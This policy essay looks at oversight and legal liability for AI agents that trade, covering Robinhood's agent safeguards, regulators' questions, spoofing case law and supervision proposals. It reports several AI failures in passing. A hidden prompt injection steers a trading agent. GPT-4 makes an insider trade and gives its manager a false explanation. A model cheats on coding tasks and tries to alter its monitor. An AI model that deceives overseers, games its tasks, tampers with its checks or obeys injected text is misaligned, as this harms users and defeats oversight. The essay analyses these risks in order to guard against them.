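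At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but customers could also tell an agent to act without asking them. The company has since let customers build agents inside its app, and its *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals that are on by default. It also advertises agents that will research and trade continuously or on a schedule, listed as coming soon. A customer who wants an agent to trade overnight has an obvious reason to turn approvals off.

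| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Keeps the agent from trading with other savings | The agent can lose everything in the account |
| Trade approval | Lets the customer stop an order beforehand | The customer can give it up |
| Notifications and activity feed | Report each trade | The trade has already happened |
| Disconnect button | Stops further instructions | Orders already sent may still trade |
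| Review by support staff | Compares the customer's request with the agent's actions | Comes after any loss, with no promise of repayment |

The disconnect button is therefore weaker than a kill function, which cancels all open orders. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* describes this limit most clearly. It is an undated set of terms for employees who tested an early version of the in-app agent. It does not bind customers, and the released product may differ. Under its terms, disabling the agent prevented new instructions but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. Testers could set automatic tasks to run as often as every minute, and with approvals off, a task could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it.

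The same agreement made testers fully responsible for spoofing and other manipulation by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". So Robinhood foresaw that an agent might place a manipulative pattern of orders without its user wanting or seeing it.

Robinhood's customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place. Robinhood does not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and it disclaims responsibility for the resulting losses. Customers must monitor their positions and ensure that the agent "is operating as intended", though Robinhood warns in the same disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

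Robinhood also states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. This claim is easier to accept for an agent the customer brings from elsewhere than for one built in the app. In the employee version, an outside company's model generated the output, but Robinhood provided the tools, the interface and the preloaded skills, and logged every exchange. The product page for in-app agents still carries a disclosure written for third-party agents.

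There are no known public figures on how many customers turn approvals off or how their agents have performed. There is also no known public case of an agent causing a large loss at a retail broker. The terms show who would bear such a loss, but not how likely it is.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and asked for answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had approved these products or talked to the companies before launch, and whether it required safeguards such as limits on order size, approval procedures and transaction logs. They also asked whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser.

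One question was whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents act on invented, outdated or manipulated information, social media rumours, or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. An agent looking for little-known companies might open a web page with hidden instructions to buy a certain share. The owner of that share could then sell at a higher price. The customer and the broker would both see a purchase that fitted the original instruction.

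Foster and Sherman also asked about herding, in which similar agents make the same trades. Suppose 1,000 customers send Robinhood's sample instruction to the same model, and each gets a recommendation to put $2,000 into the same small company. Together they would buy $2 million of its shares, more than a normal day's trading for some small companies. Each order would still be too small to trigger a pre-trade control on order size.

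The SEC is not known to have replied publicly by early December. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) found no reply two weeks after the deadline and offered an ordinary explanation, that the letter was a request from members of the minority party, which the SEC could answer privately or ignore. Atkins had already said in May that, as a general principle, regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. The blog post points out that this settles who is responsible when a broker builds the agent. It is much less clear who has "deployed" an agent when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects the two.

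The SEC's leadership is also wary of acting too early. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, warned that an agency that is "too slow, too rigid" can suffocate innovation. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025.

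### FINRA's list and Selig's refrigerator

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggested that brokers consider where to keep a person involved, how to record an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. The 2027 report also discussed agents.

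This guidance creates no new duties, and FINRA wrote it mainly for brokers' own use of AI. A broker can decide where to put a human reviewer in its own process. When the agent belongs to a customer, the broker can restrict the tools it offers the agent and record each request, but the broker does not choose the model or write the agent's instructions.

The CFTC (2026) devoted its first Frontier Forum, a public event on 28 October, to AI and agentic finance. One of the two sessions covered whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when AI agents trade for market participants, and the agenda included no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

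The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a household appliance that earns rewards on cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) identified the appliance as a refrigerator and reported that Selig used the example to ask whether the developer must register, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades.

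The last of these questions is easy to answer at Robinhood, where the account is in the customer's name. It is harder in cryptocurrency markets, where an agent can hold assets and trade without a broker. Selig said the current framework depends on regulators being able to identify each participant and its role. If they cannot, the customer, the developer and the maker of the refrigerator could each deny having made the trade.

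Selig also thought agents might benefit smaller traders and businesses by giving them risk-management tools that only institutions have had. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, but the questions he raised are still unresolved.

### Three possible supervisors

The customer, the broker and the AI developer could each supervise an agent. Each has something that the other two need.

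| Possible supervisor | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Knowledge of the goal and of the household's finances; power to approve trades and disconnect the agent | Time, expertise, and a view of why the model chose a trade |
| Broker | Every order, the account's positions, and the power to block | Control of an outside model; often the customer's real purpose |
| AI developer | Knowledge of the model and the ability to change it | The power to cancel orders; a full picture of the customer's finances; usually a licence or a duty under securities law |

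Under Robinhood's terms, the customer is the named supervisor, but the customer is also the weakest one. Even professional traders at Citigroup clicked through warnings on a screen built for their work. A customer who receives a dozen approval requests during a working day has less training and more distractions, and will probably start approving them by habit. When approvals are off, notifications work well for the customer only if the agent trades rarely.

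The developer is best placed to correct a fault that affects many customers. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, one change can fix it for everyone. But the model is a general-purpose product, and requests to buy shares may be a tiny part of its use. Foster and Sherman observed that AI firms have so far operated largely outside securities regulation. The model-risk guidance for American banks also excludes AI agents.

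Of the three, only the broker sees every order before it reaches the market and can stop it. Without understanding the model, it could cap the size of each order, limit how much of an account goes into one company's shares, and pause an agent that suddenly trades fifty times in an hour. These checks would have stopped the agent that bought $100 of shares every minute, but not the one that put $2,000 into each of five obscure companies, because some customers want to invest that way.

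Robinhood may also know more than its disclaimer suggests. It advertises that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. If so, it can compare the instruction with the trades after a complaint, and it might be able to do some of that automatically before one. The obstacle may be more legal and commercial than technical, because a broker that judges whether trades suit a customer's instruction takes on work, and perhaps duties, that the present terms are designed to avoid.

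### Why professionals are waiting

Institutional traders, who have far more help with supervision, are in less of a hurry to use AI agents. In late November 2026, they told St. Clair (*Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, 2026) that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep people in their jobs for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but it fits the FMSB's finding in February that firms in wholesale markets are not known to use generative AI directly in trading.

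Institutions do use agents for research. The asset manager Man Group has one that generates trading ideas, writes the code and tests it on past data, according to the CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026). People can examine those ideas before any money is at risk, whereas a retail agent may go from idea to order in a minute.

That opinion article argues that when a system trades by itself, accountability moves from individual trades to the system's design, meaning its limits, thresholds and the conditions under which it must call a person. An investment committee can approve such a design and answer for it, but retail agents have no equivalent designer. The AI company trained the model, the broker chose the tools, and the customer wrote a one-sentence instruction, perhaps without knowing that it left seven questions open.

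The main risk described in the article is governance drift, in which a system gains autonomy step by step while oversight stays the same. At an institution, somebody should have to approve each step, but a retail customer can take the largest one, from approving every trade to approving none, by changing one setting after a profitable week.

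## Who is liable when no person intended the trade?

Once a customer turns approvals off, an agent can break a rule without anyone deciding that it should. If the agent spoofs, other traders lose the same amount whether a person planned the misleading orders or the agent learned to place them, but whether anyone committed an offence may depend on which of these happened.

### Intent, recklessness and effects

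American law on futures and other derivatives defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. The regulator, the CFTC, explains in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) that recklessness is not enough, because the trader must have meant to cancel. But the CFTC need not show that the trader also meant to manipulate the price, and a single order can be an offence.

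The same part of the statute bans two other practices. Disrupting the market during the closing period, when the settlement price is set, is an offence only if done intentionally or recklessly. Buying above the lowest price on offer, or selling below the highest bid, is an offence regardless of intent. This second ban is of little use against most algorithms, though, because they can't commit the offence on an exchange that automatically matches each order with the best available price.

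To prove price manipulation, the CFTC long had to show that the accused specifically intended to create an artificial price, that the price was artificial, and that the accused caused it. One commissioner complained that the agency had won only one contested case in 38 years under this test, according to the law firm Skadden (2014). The newer Rule 180.1 bans "intentionally or recklessly" using manipulative devices or schemes to defraud (text from FindLaw). The CFTC applies it whether or not anyone intended or created an artificial price. Recklessness here means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of the danger.

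David Yeres, a defence lawyer, objected that this standard is wrong for genuine trades on an open market, where only specific intent separates innocent trading from manipulation. The objection has some force, since anyone who sends a large order knows it may move the price. It is weaker for spoofing, because the misleading orders are not meant to be filled.

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. This test concerns the order's effect and does not mention the trader's purpose. The article expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. A trader's only defence is to show that the order had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted, and regulators have accepted few. A companion directive also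 requires member states to make serious manipulation a crime punishable by prison, but that requirement covers only intentional acts.

In 2010, the English Court of Appeal interpreted earlier British law in a similar way. Winterflood, a market maker whose trades had helped to inflate a company's share price, argued that the regulator had to prove that its purpose was to mislead the market. The court disagreed, and Winterflood paid a £4 million fine.

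| Rule | What the authorities must prove about someone's mind | Result if nobody knew what the system had learned |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in derivatives | Intent to cancel when placing the order | Probably no offence |
| US price manipulation, older test | Specific intent to create an artificial price | No offence |
| US Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | An offence only if someone recklessly ignored the danger |
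| EU regulation, misleading signals | Nothing | The firm may be in breach |
| EU directive, criminal manipulation | Intent | No offence |

The American ban on spoofing does not cover shares. For shares, the SEC relies on general provisions against fraud and manipulation, most of which also require intent or recklessness.

### What Coscia asked his programmer for

When a person designs a program to spoof, a court can find the intent in the design. Michael Coscia traded for about ten weeks in 2011 with two programs he had commissioned from Jeremiah Park. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes one sequence of trades. He offered five copper futures for sale slightly above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at rising prices, and the five contracts sold. It then reversed the procedure, placing sell orders for 184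 contracts and buying five back one price step lower. At the standard contract size, that earned about $62.50 in two-thirds of a second. He repeated this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order traded or the small order was complete. On the Chicago exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders traded, but only 0.08 per cent of the large ones.

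Coscia's lawyers replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing measurable distinguished him from the rest. The court answered that a legitimate trader cancels because of something that happens after the order is placed, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to trade. Because direct evidence of intent is usually hard to find, the court allowed the jury to infer it from the whole record. Park's testimony made that inference much easier, because the rules he described had no obvious purpose except to keep the large orders from trading.

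### A developer and his client

Prosecutors did not charge Park. At the later trial of another developer, Jitesh Thakkar, they explained that Park had not known Coscia intended any wrongdoing. Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. Prosecutors said Sarao's trading contributed to the flash crash of 2010, but he used Edge's software in 2013, so it played no part in the crash.

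Sarao had asked for a "back-of-the-book" function. It kept his large orders last in the queue at their price, where they were least likely to trade, and cancelled an order as soon as any part of it traded. Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019) describes the case against Thakkar, the first American spoofing prosecution of someone who was not a trader. To win a conviction, the government had to show that Thakkar gave Sarao substantial help and that he was aware of the spoofing or had reason to be.

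Sarao testified for the government that he was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the software was for. But he conceded that they had never agreed to spoof and that he alone had decided when to place and cancel orders. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial. The jury could not agree on the remaining charges, with ten of the twelve reportedly favouring acquittal, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). The government then dropped the case.

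The CFTC had sued Thakkar and Edge separately. Rosen (2020) reported in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* that the agency had agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar. Edge consented to an order finding that it had aided Sarao's spoofing. It paid $72,600, which was its $24,200 fee plus a penalty of twice that amount, and accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in these markets. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020), Edge built the function knowing what Sarao planned to do with it.

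A company can know something only through its people, yet no individual at Edge paid a penalty. The order was also a settlement, so it is weak evidence of what a court would have decided. The jury's split is stronger evidence, because most jurors would not convict a developer even though the client had specified a suspicious function and testified against him.

### Ether at 250 times its price

Civil courts also look for a person's state of mind when a program makes the trade. On 19 April 2017, thirteen trades went through on Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine itself did about 98 per cent of the market-making on its platform. Six days before the trades, its staff had changed some passwords without updating the program that fetched outside prices, so the program stopped placing orders. The remaining orders traded until few were left. From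 those few prices, the platform calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever there were too few orders to calculate a better one. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

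In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it, or in some circumstances ought to know it. Both sides had used software and nobody knew about the trades when they happened, so four of the five judges asked what the programmer had known.

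The majority's test for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept the offer except by mistake, and wrote the program to exploit that. Anything the programmer or the person running the software learned later, up to the moment of the contract, also counts. The test clearly favoured Boonen, because he had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, thought such trades unlikely, and did not know about Quoine's fault. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

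Lord Mance dissented. He thought the majority's test nearly impossible to meet, because it required Boonen to have known in advance that every trade at his fallback price would be an error. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The evidence on that was clear, since Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". No one had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else, so Mance would have let Quoine cancel them.

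The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that an automated contract will stand, and it left the cost with the company whose oversight caused the problem. Mance's approach prevents a windfall that nobody bargained for. It also does not depend on anyone having foreseen what the software would do, although that advantage mattered little in this case.

### When the system learned the strategy

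Suppose a firm trains a market-making system to maximise profit and releases it on Monday. The system has learned to spoof in simulation, as some experimental agents have, but nobody at the firm has noticed. That day it places 10,000 large orders and only eight trade, the same proportion as in Coscia's case. On Tuesday morning a trader receives a surveillance alert describing the pattern, sees good profits and leaves the system running.

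| Approach | Monday, before anyone knows | From Tuesday, after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia: what did the trader order? | A similar trading record, but an instruction only to make a profit | The trader's decision to continue is evidence of intent or recklessness |
| Thakkar: what did the developer know? | There is no offender for the developer to have helped | The developer is liable only after learning of the spoofing and helping it continue |
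| Quoine majority: what did the programmer know? | Nothing about this strategy | The trader's knowledge counts for later contracts |
| Mance: what would a reasonable trader have thought? | The orders were misleading | The same |
| EU regulation: what signals did the orders give? | The firm may be in breach | The same, with stronger evidence against the trader |

The approach used in Coscia's case does not work here because the trading record is no longer evidence of anyone's plan. In his case, the statistics confirmed Park's testimony, but here they show only how the system behaves. Even on Tuesday, the trader could say that all market makers cancel most of their orders and that the alert looked like a false alarm.

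The majority in *Quoine* did not distinguish between two properties of deterministic software, that its output is repeatable and that it does just what a programmer told it to do. If a firm stops training a neural network before release, the network may give the same output for the same input every time, even though no programmer chose those outputs. A court that asked what the programmer knew would then clear the firm of almost anything the system had learned to do, at least until someone noticed it. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley likewise thought the arguments might have been much harder to resolve if the computer had set its own price limits.

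Mance's test still applies to Monday's trades because it relies on hindsight. It could justify making the firm return its gains, but not a conviction, because a criminal court must decide what a person actually knew, not what someone would have thought. Undoing the trades would also be harder than at Quoine, because the other traders may have resold what they bought by the next morning.

A breach is easiest to establish under the European approach, but identifying a liable person is difficult. Where a company manipulates the market, Article 12 also applies, in accordance with national law, to the people who took part in the decision to carry out the activity. Nobody decided to place Monday's orders, but someone did decide to release the system, and a court would have to rule on whether that was enough for Article 12 to apply to them.

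Insider dealing raises a similar problem, because the offence depends on possessing and using inside information. Poelzig and Dittrich, in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, argue that a firm should count as possessing any inside information that its system takes in. EU law then presumes that the firm used the information, and the firm could hardly prove otherwise if it cannot reconstruct how the system reached its decision. They would therefore extend an existing defence for companies with effective internal safeguards to anyone who builds strong controls on data and access into an AI system and monitors it continuously. Under their proposal, the fictional firm in Apollo's GPT-4 experiment would probably have been liable, because it had told its agent that the manager disapproved of insider trading but nothing stopped an employee from sending the agent a tip.

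### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such cases leave a "responsibility gap" that no better investigation could close. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing how the machine will behave and being able to change that.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can, even in principle, predict everything it will do.
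4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias thought that society could avoid the gap only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

The usual reply accepts the third premise and rejects the second. People who deploy a system they know is unpredictable are responsible for that choice. A tiger's keeper cannot predict when it will bite, but English law makes the keeper pay for the injuries without proof of carelessness. A trading firm has more control than the keeper. It may be unable to predict a particular order, but it can limit the system's size and speed, restrict its actions, or decline to use it. The firm also does not have to foresee the exact strategy. The majority in *Quoine* held that a programmer need only have contemplated the type of mistake that later occurs, and researchers have for years published simulations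 in which trading systems learn to manipulate markets.

This reply works well against a firm that ignored a known danger. However, it holds the firm responsible for taking a risk, which is a different and usually less serious wrong than spoofing. If the firm tested the system thoroughly, set tight limits and watched it closely, it may have done nothing wrong, even though the other traders lost money. The law can make the firm compensate them, but nobody deserves punishment. The philosopher John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016.

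The argument that choosing to deploy an agent makes someone responsible for its trades is also less convincing for retail customers. A customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account has made that choice too, but lacks a professional trading firm's knowledge and means of testing. If the choice were enough, the customer would carry the same responsibility as the firm despite understanding the danger less.

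### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over without understanding the situation.

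The prosecution over a 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits this pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The fit is only partial because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

The person with access to the kill function is the obvious candidate for blame, though the public record gives little support to the idea that regulators single such people out. If the market-making system had caused a crash on Monday, investigators would find a trader whose job was to watch it and who did not stop it. They would have more trouble showing who had chosen a reward that made spoofing profitable. In the Knight and Citigroup cases, regulators fined the companies and left the technician and the trader alone. How the firms treated their own staff is mostly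 unknown.

The pattern fits retail trading better. Robinhood's terms made employees who tested its in-app agent responsible for manipulation they had not intended. Testers could switch the agent off, but they could not inspect or retrain the model behind it.

### Who should pay?

If a court cannot find intent, it could base liability on negligence or impose strict liability instead. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the legal scholar Yesha Yadav argued that all the traditional standards fit algorithmic trading badly. Intent is hard to find when programs respond to one another in ways that nobody planned. Negligence is hard to establish because even careful firms' algorithms make errors. Strict liability requires a firm to pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so a firm could have to pay for errors that it had no reasonable way to prevent.

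| Remedy | Who pays | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Likely effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to supervise | The manager or the firm | Inadequate supervision and, under American securities law, a breach by whoever was supervised | Better monitoring and records, but also paperwork meant mainly as a defence |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, usually the firm | A duty of care, carelessness, and a loss that it caused | Precautions that a court would expect |
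| Strict liability | The firm and its insurer | That the system's orders caused the harm | All worthwhile precautions, and less use of systems that remain dangerous |
| Developer liability | The software or AI company | Knowledge of the client's plan, or a defect, depending on the law | Safer design, higher prices and perhaps less care by users |

In American securities law, a charge of failing to supervise requires a violation by "another person", and software is not a person. Even if Congress extended the wording to software, the supervisor could still escape liability when the underlying offence requires intent, because no person had it and the software may not have it either. The charge would work better with a rule based on the effects of the orders, under which they can be a breach without proof of intent.

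In American futures law, the CFTC's Regulation 166.3 makes poor supervision a violation in itself, so a registered firm could be liable for a badly supervised system even if nobody could prove spoofing. But the rule covers only those registered with the CFTC, and a firm that trades only its own money may not be registered.

Private claims for negligence face a different obstacle because English and American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, and most traders on an exchange are strangers to each other. A regulator avoids this obstacle if a statute allows it to penalise negligence.

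The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects which systems firms use. Suppose a system earns its owner $400,000 a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing other traders to lose $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. Safeguards costing $250,000 a year would reduce the chance to 2 per cent and the expected loss to $200,000. They are worth buying because they prevent $300,000 of expected losses. But even with them, the system earns its owner only $150,000 a year, less than the $200,000 it is expected to cost others.

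| Liability rule | What the firm does | Firm's expected profit | Expected loss left with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for intentional harm | Runs the system without safeguards | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Negligence | Buys the safeguards and runs the system | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Strict liability | Does not run the system | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, a firm that has taken reasonable care does not pay for the harm its trading still causes, so it has no reason to take that harm into account. Strict liability gives it a reason, because the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was.

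That advantage disappears if victims and regulators seldom trace the harm to its source. If they succeed only one time in four, a strictly liable firm expects to pay $125,000 without the safeguards and $50,000 with them. The firm would then earn $275,000 by running the system without safeguards and $100,000 by running it with them, so it would choose the most dangerous option. Quadrupling the damages would correct this in theory, but a small firm might go bankrupt before paying them. For learned spoofing, and especially for tacit collusion, the chance of detection may therefore matter more than the liability standard.

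Strict liability could also discourage useful trading, because a market maker that feared unlimited claims might withdraw when prices became volatile. A narrower rule would make the firm return whatever it gained from the misleading orders, without proof of fault, and reserve penalties for recklessness or intent. This answers part of Yadav's objection, since the firm would lose only money it should not have made. The narrower rule would do little for victims of an accident like Knight's, in which the firm made a huge loss and so had no gain to return.

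Azzutti and colleagues doubt that liability after the event can be enough. They propose adding checks before deployment, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. This would help with harm that nobody can trace, but regulators would need to understand the systems well enough to classify them by risk.

Making the developer liable would put the cost on the party that can correct a fault for every user at once, but the losses could be very large. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao's use of Edge's software had cost other traders about $10 million, more than 400 times the company's fee. Few small developers could insure against that, and a large AI company might forbid customers to trade with its models. A developer liable for every loss would also have to pay for those caused by users' reckless instructions.

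Lawmakers have moved only slightly in this direction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not losses from trading. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their loss.

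## Which changes would make someone answerable in practice?

A liability rule works only if somebody can trace a loss to a system and to the people behind it. Some proposals for better supervision would make this easier, while others aim to prevent losses or stop them sooner.

### Two owners for every system

Suppose a market-making system starts quoting absurd prices after retraining. Under the FMSB's proposal for two named owners, the code owner would have to explain why the tests missed the fault, and the business owner why the system was allowed to trade in such large amounts.

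A firm can also name an owner who has no real control. If a manager owns 60 algorithms and each needs an hour's attention a week, supervising them takes 60 hours a week, before any other work. Naming that manager as the owner mostly settles in advance who will be blamed if an algorithm fails.

The FMSB says the people responsible need alerts, measures of what the system is doing, and manual and automatic ways to intervene. A regulator could test this by asking an owner, without notice, to stop the system in a rehearsal and timing how long it takes. If the owner has to find someone in IT first, the test has shown that the owner does not control the system.

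### Watching outputs or explaining the model

The FMSB argues that firms should put more effort into monitoring what complex models produce, because attempts to explain how the models reach their decisions will meet practical limits. Even if nobody can say why a neural network expected a share to rise, anyone can check later whether it did. At a minimum, validators would confirm that the model gives the same output under equivalent conditions. Explanations can also mislead, as when GPT-4 gave its fictional manager a legitimate-sounding reason for an insider trade.

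Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a stricter, personal view in a 2024 speech. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported him as saying that managers need more than a simplified understanding of their algorithms, and that a manager who picks a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any problem that the difference causes. On his view, if nobody can explain a model, that is a reason to consider a simpler one.

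Output monitoring works well when the harm shows in the output, as with a bad forecast or an oversized position, but badly when the harm lies in the reason for a decision. An order based on an insider tip can look exactly like one based on research. One of the FMSB's own case studies shows a similar difficulty. In it, a firm's AI reads emails, call notes and trading records, then recommends a worse price for a client who has been trading less. If the client objects, the firm may be unable to show why the price changed. Monitoring could reveal that similar clients got different prices, but not whether the difference was justified.

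Monitoring also covers only conditions that have occurred. A model can forecast accurately for three years without ever meeting a crash.

### Limits that the model cannot change

For such cases the FMSB relies on pre-trade controls and position limits outside the AI. If a system may hold at most $5 million of shares and they fall by 20 per cent, it loses at most $1 million, whatever led it to buy them. A separate limit on losses would stop it from rebuilding the position and losing again.

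The limits must be kept outside the trading system's code, and the system must not be able to change them. The AFM describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a language model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model also began to conceal its actions and tried to alter the code that monitored it. A trading system with permission to edit its own limits could tamper with them in a similar way.

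### AI that supervises AI

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. One alternative is a second system that reviews each proposed order, along with the instruction behind it and the account's recent trades, and then passes it, blocks it or refers it to a person. If a customer told an agent to buy $100 of a share whenever it fell by 2 per cent in a day, this system could hold a second purchase on the same day and ask whether the customer wanted it.

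The FMSB does not expect trading firms to hand supervision to AI in the near term, and says that putting AI inside the control layer could create new risks for the whole market. Regulators may still use AI in their own supervision. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA build a supervisory model that uses AI agents, according to Family Wealth Report.

An extra check takes time. A two-second delay hardly matters to a customer buying $500 of shares, who would lose five cents if the price rose by 0.01 per cent during the delay. A market maker that had to wait two seconds to replace an outdated quote would repeatedly lose money to faster traders. It could apply simple, fast limits to each order and have the second system review patterns of orders just after they go out, but that system could then only stop harm sooner, not prevent it.

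False alarms are a larger problem, because manipulation is rare. Suppose a firm sends a million sequences of orders a day, ten of them manipulative. A supervisor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest sequence in 1,000 produces about 1,009 alerts. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 21 people an eight-hour day. The firm could require stronger evidence before stopping a trade automatically and send doubtful cases to staff, but this would also let more manipulation through.

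The trading system and the system supervising it may also share blind spots. Suppose the trading system makes 100 dangerous errors and the supervisor normally misses 5 per cent of errors. About five errors get through if the two fail independently, but 60 get through if training on the same data makes the supervisor miss 60 per cent of this system's errors.

A firm can reduce the overlap by choosing a different model and supplier for the supervisor, adding fixed rules, and planting known errors in tests to count how many the supervisor misses. Independence may still be hard to achieve. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November about traders using a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

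The supervising system also needs a human owner who chooses its threshold and answers for what it lets through. Otherwise, the accountability gap moves from the trading system to the supervising system.

### Records that an outsider can replay

The AFM wants firms to keep records of model versions, retraining and human interventions. These records would be most useful if an investigator could rerun a decision. For that, the firm would also have to save, for each order, the data and instructions the system received, its output, and the checks the order passed.

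The investigator could then load the same version, feed it the same data and see whether it sends the same order. Removing one input at a time would show which inputs mattered. If the order disappears when the investigator deletes an email about an unannounced merger, the email probably influenced the trade. This gives part of an explanation even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. Systems that involve chance would need many reruns.

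Replay is impossible if the supplier has retired the model or never recorded the version. The AFM therefore wants contracts with suppliers to preserve traceability. Many firms depend heavily on suppliers. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, only 24 per cent of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. These figures come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which summarised a Financial Times report in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

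It also warns against treating a language model's summary of events as evidence, because the model may fill gaps in the data with plausible but invented details. A firm that let an agent write its own trading log would have a readable record but could not be sure it was accurate.

### Naming the person behind an agent

Good records at one firm don't help a broker that receives an order from an unknown agent. Under the AFM's proposal, every agent that can send, change, route or cancel orders would have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any agents it created would inherit its regulatory status.

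The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also thinks firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). An agent could attach a digital credential to each order. The credential might identify the customer and authorize the agent to buy shares, for up to $500 an order, until the end of the month. The broker could then reject an order for $2,000 without knowing anything about the model.

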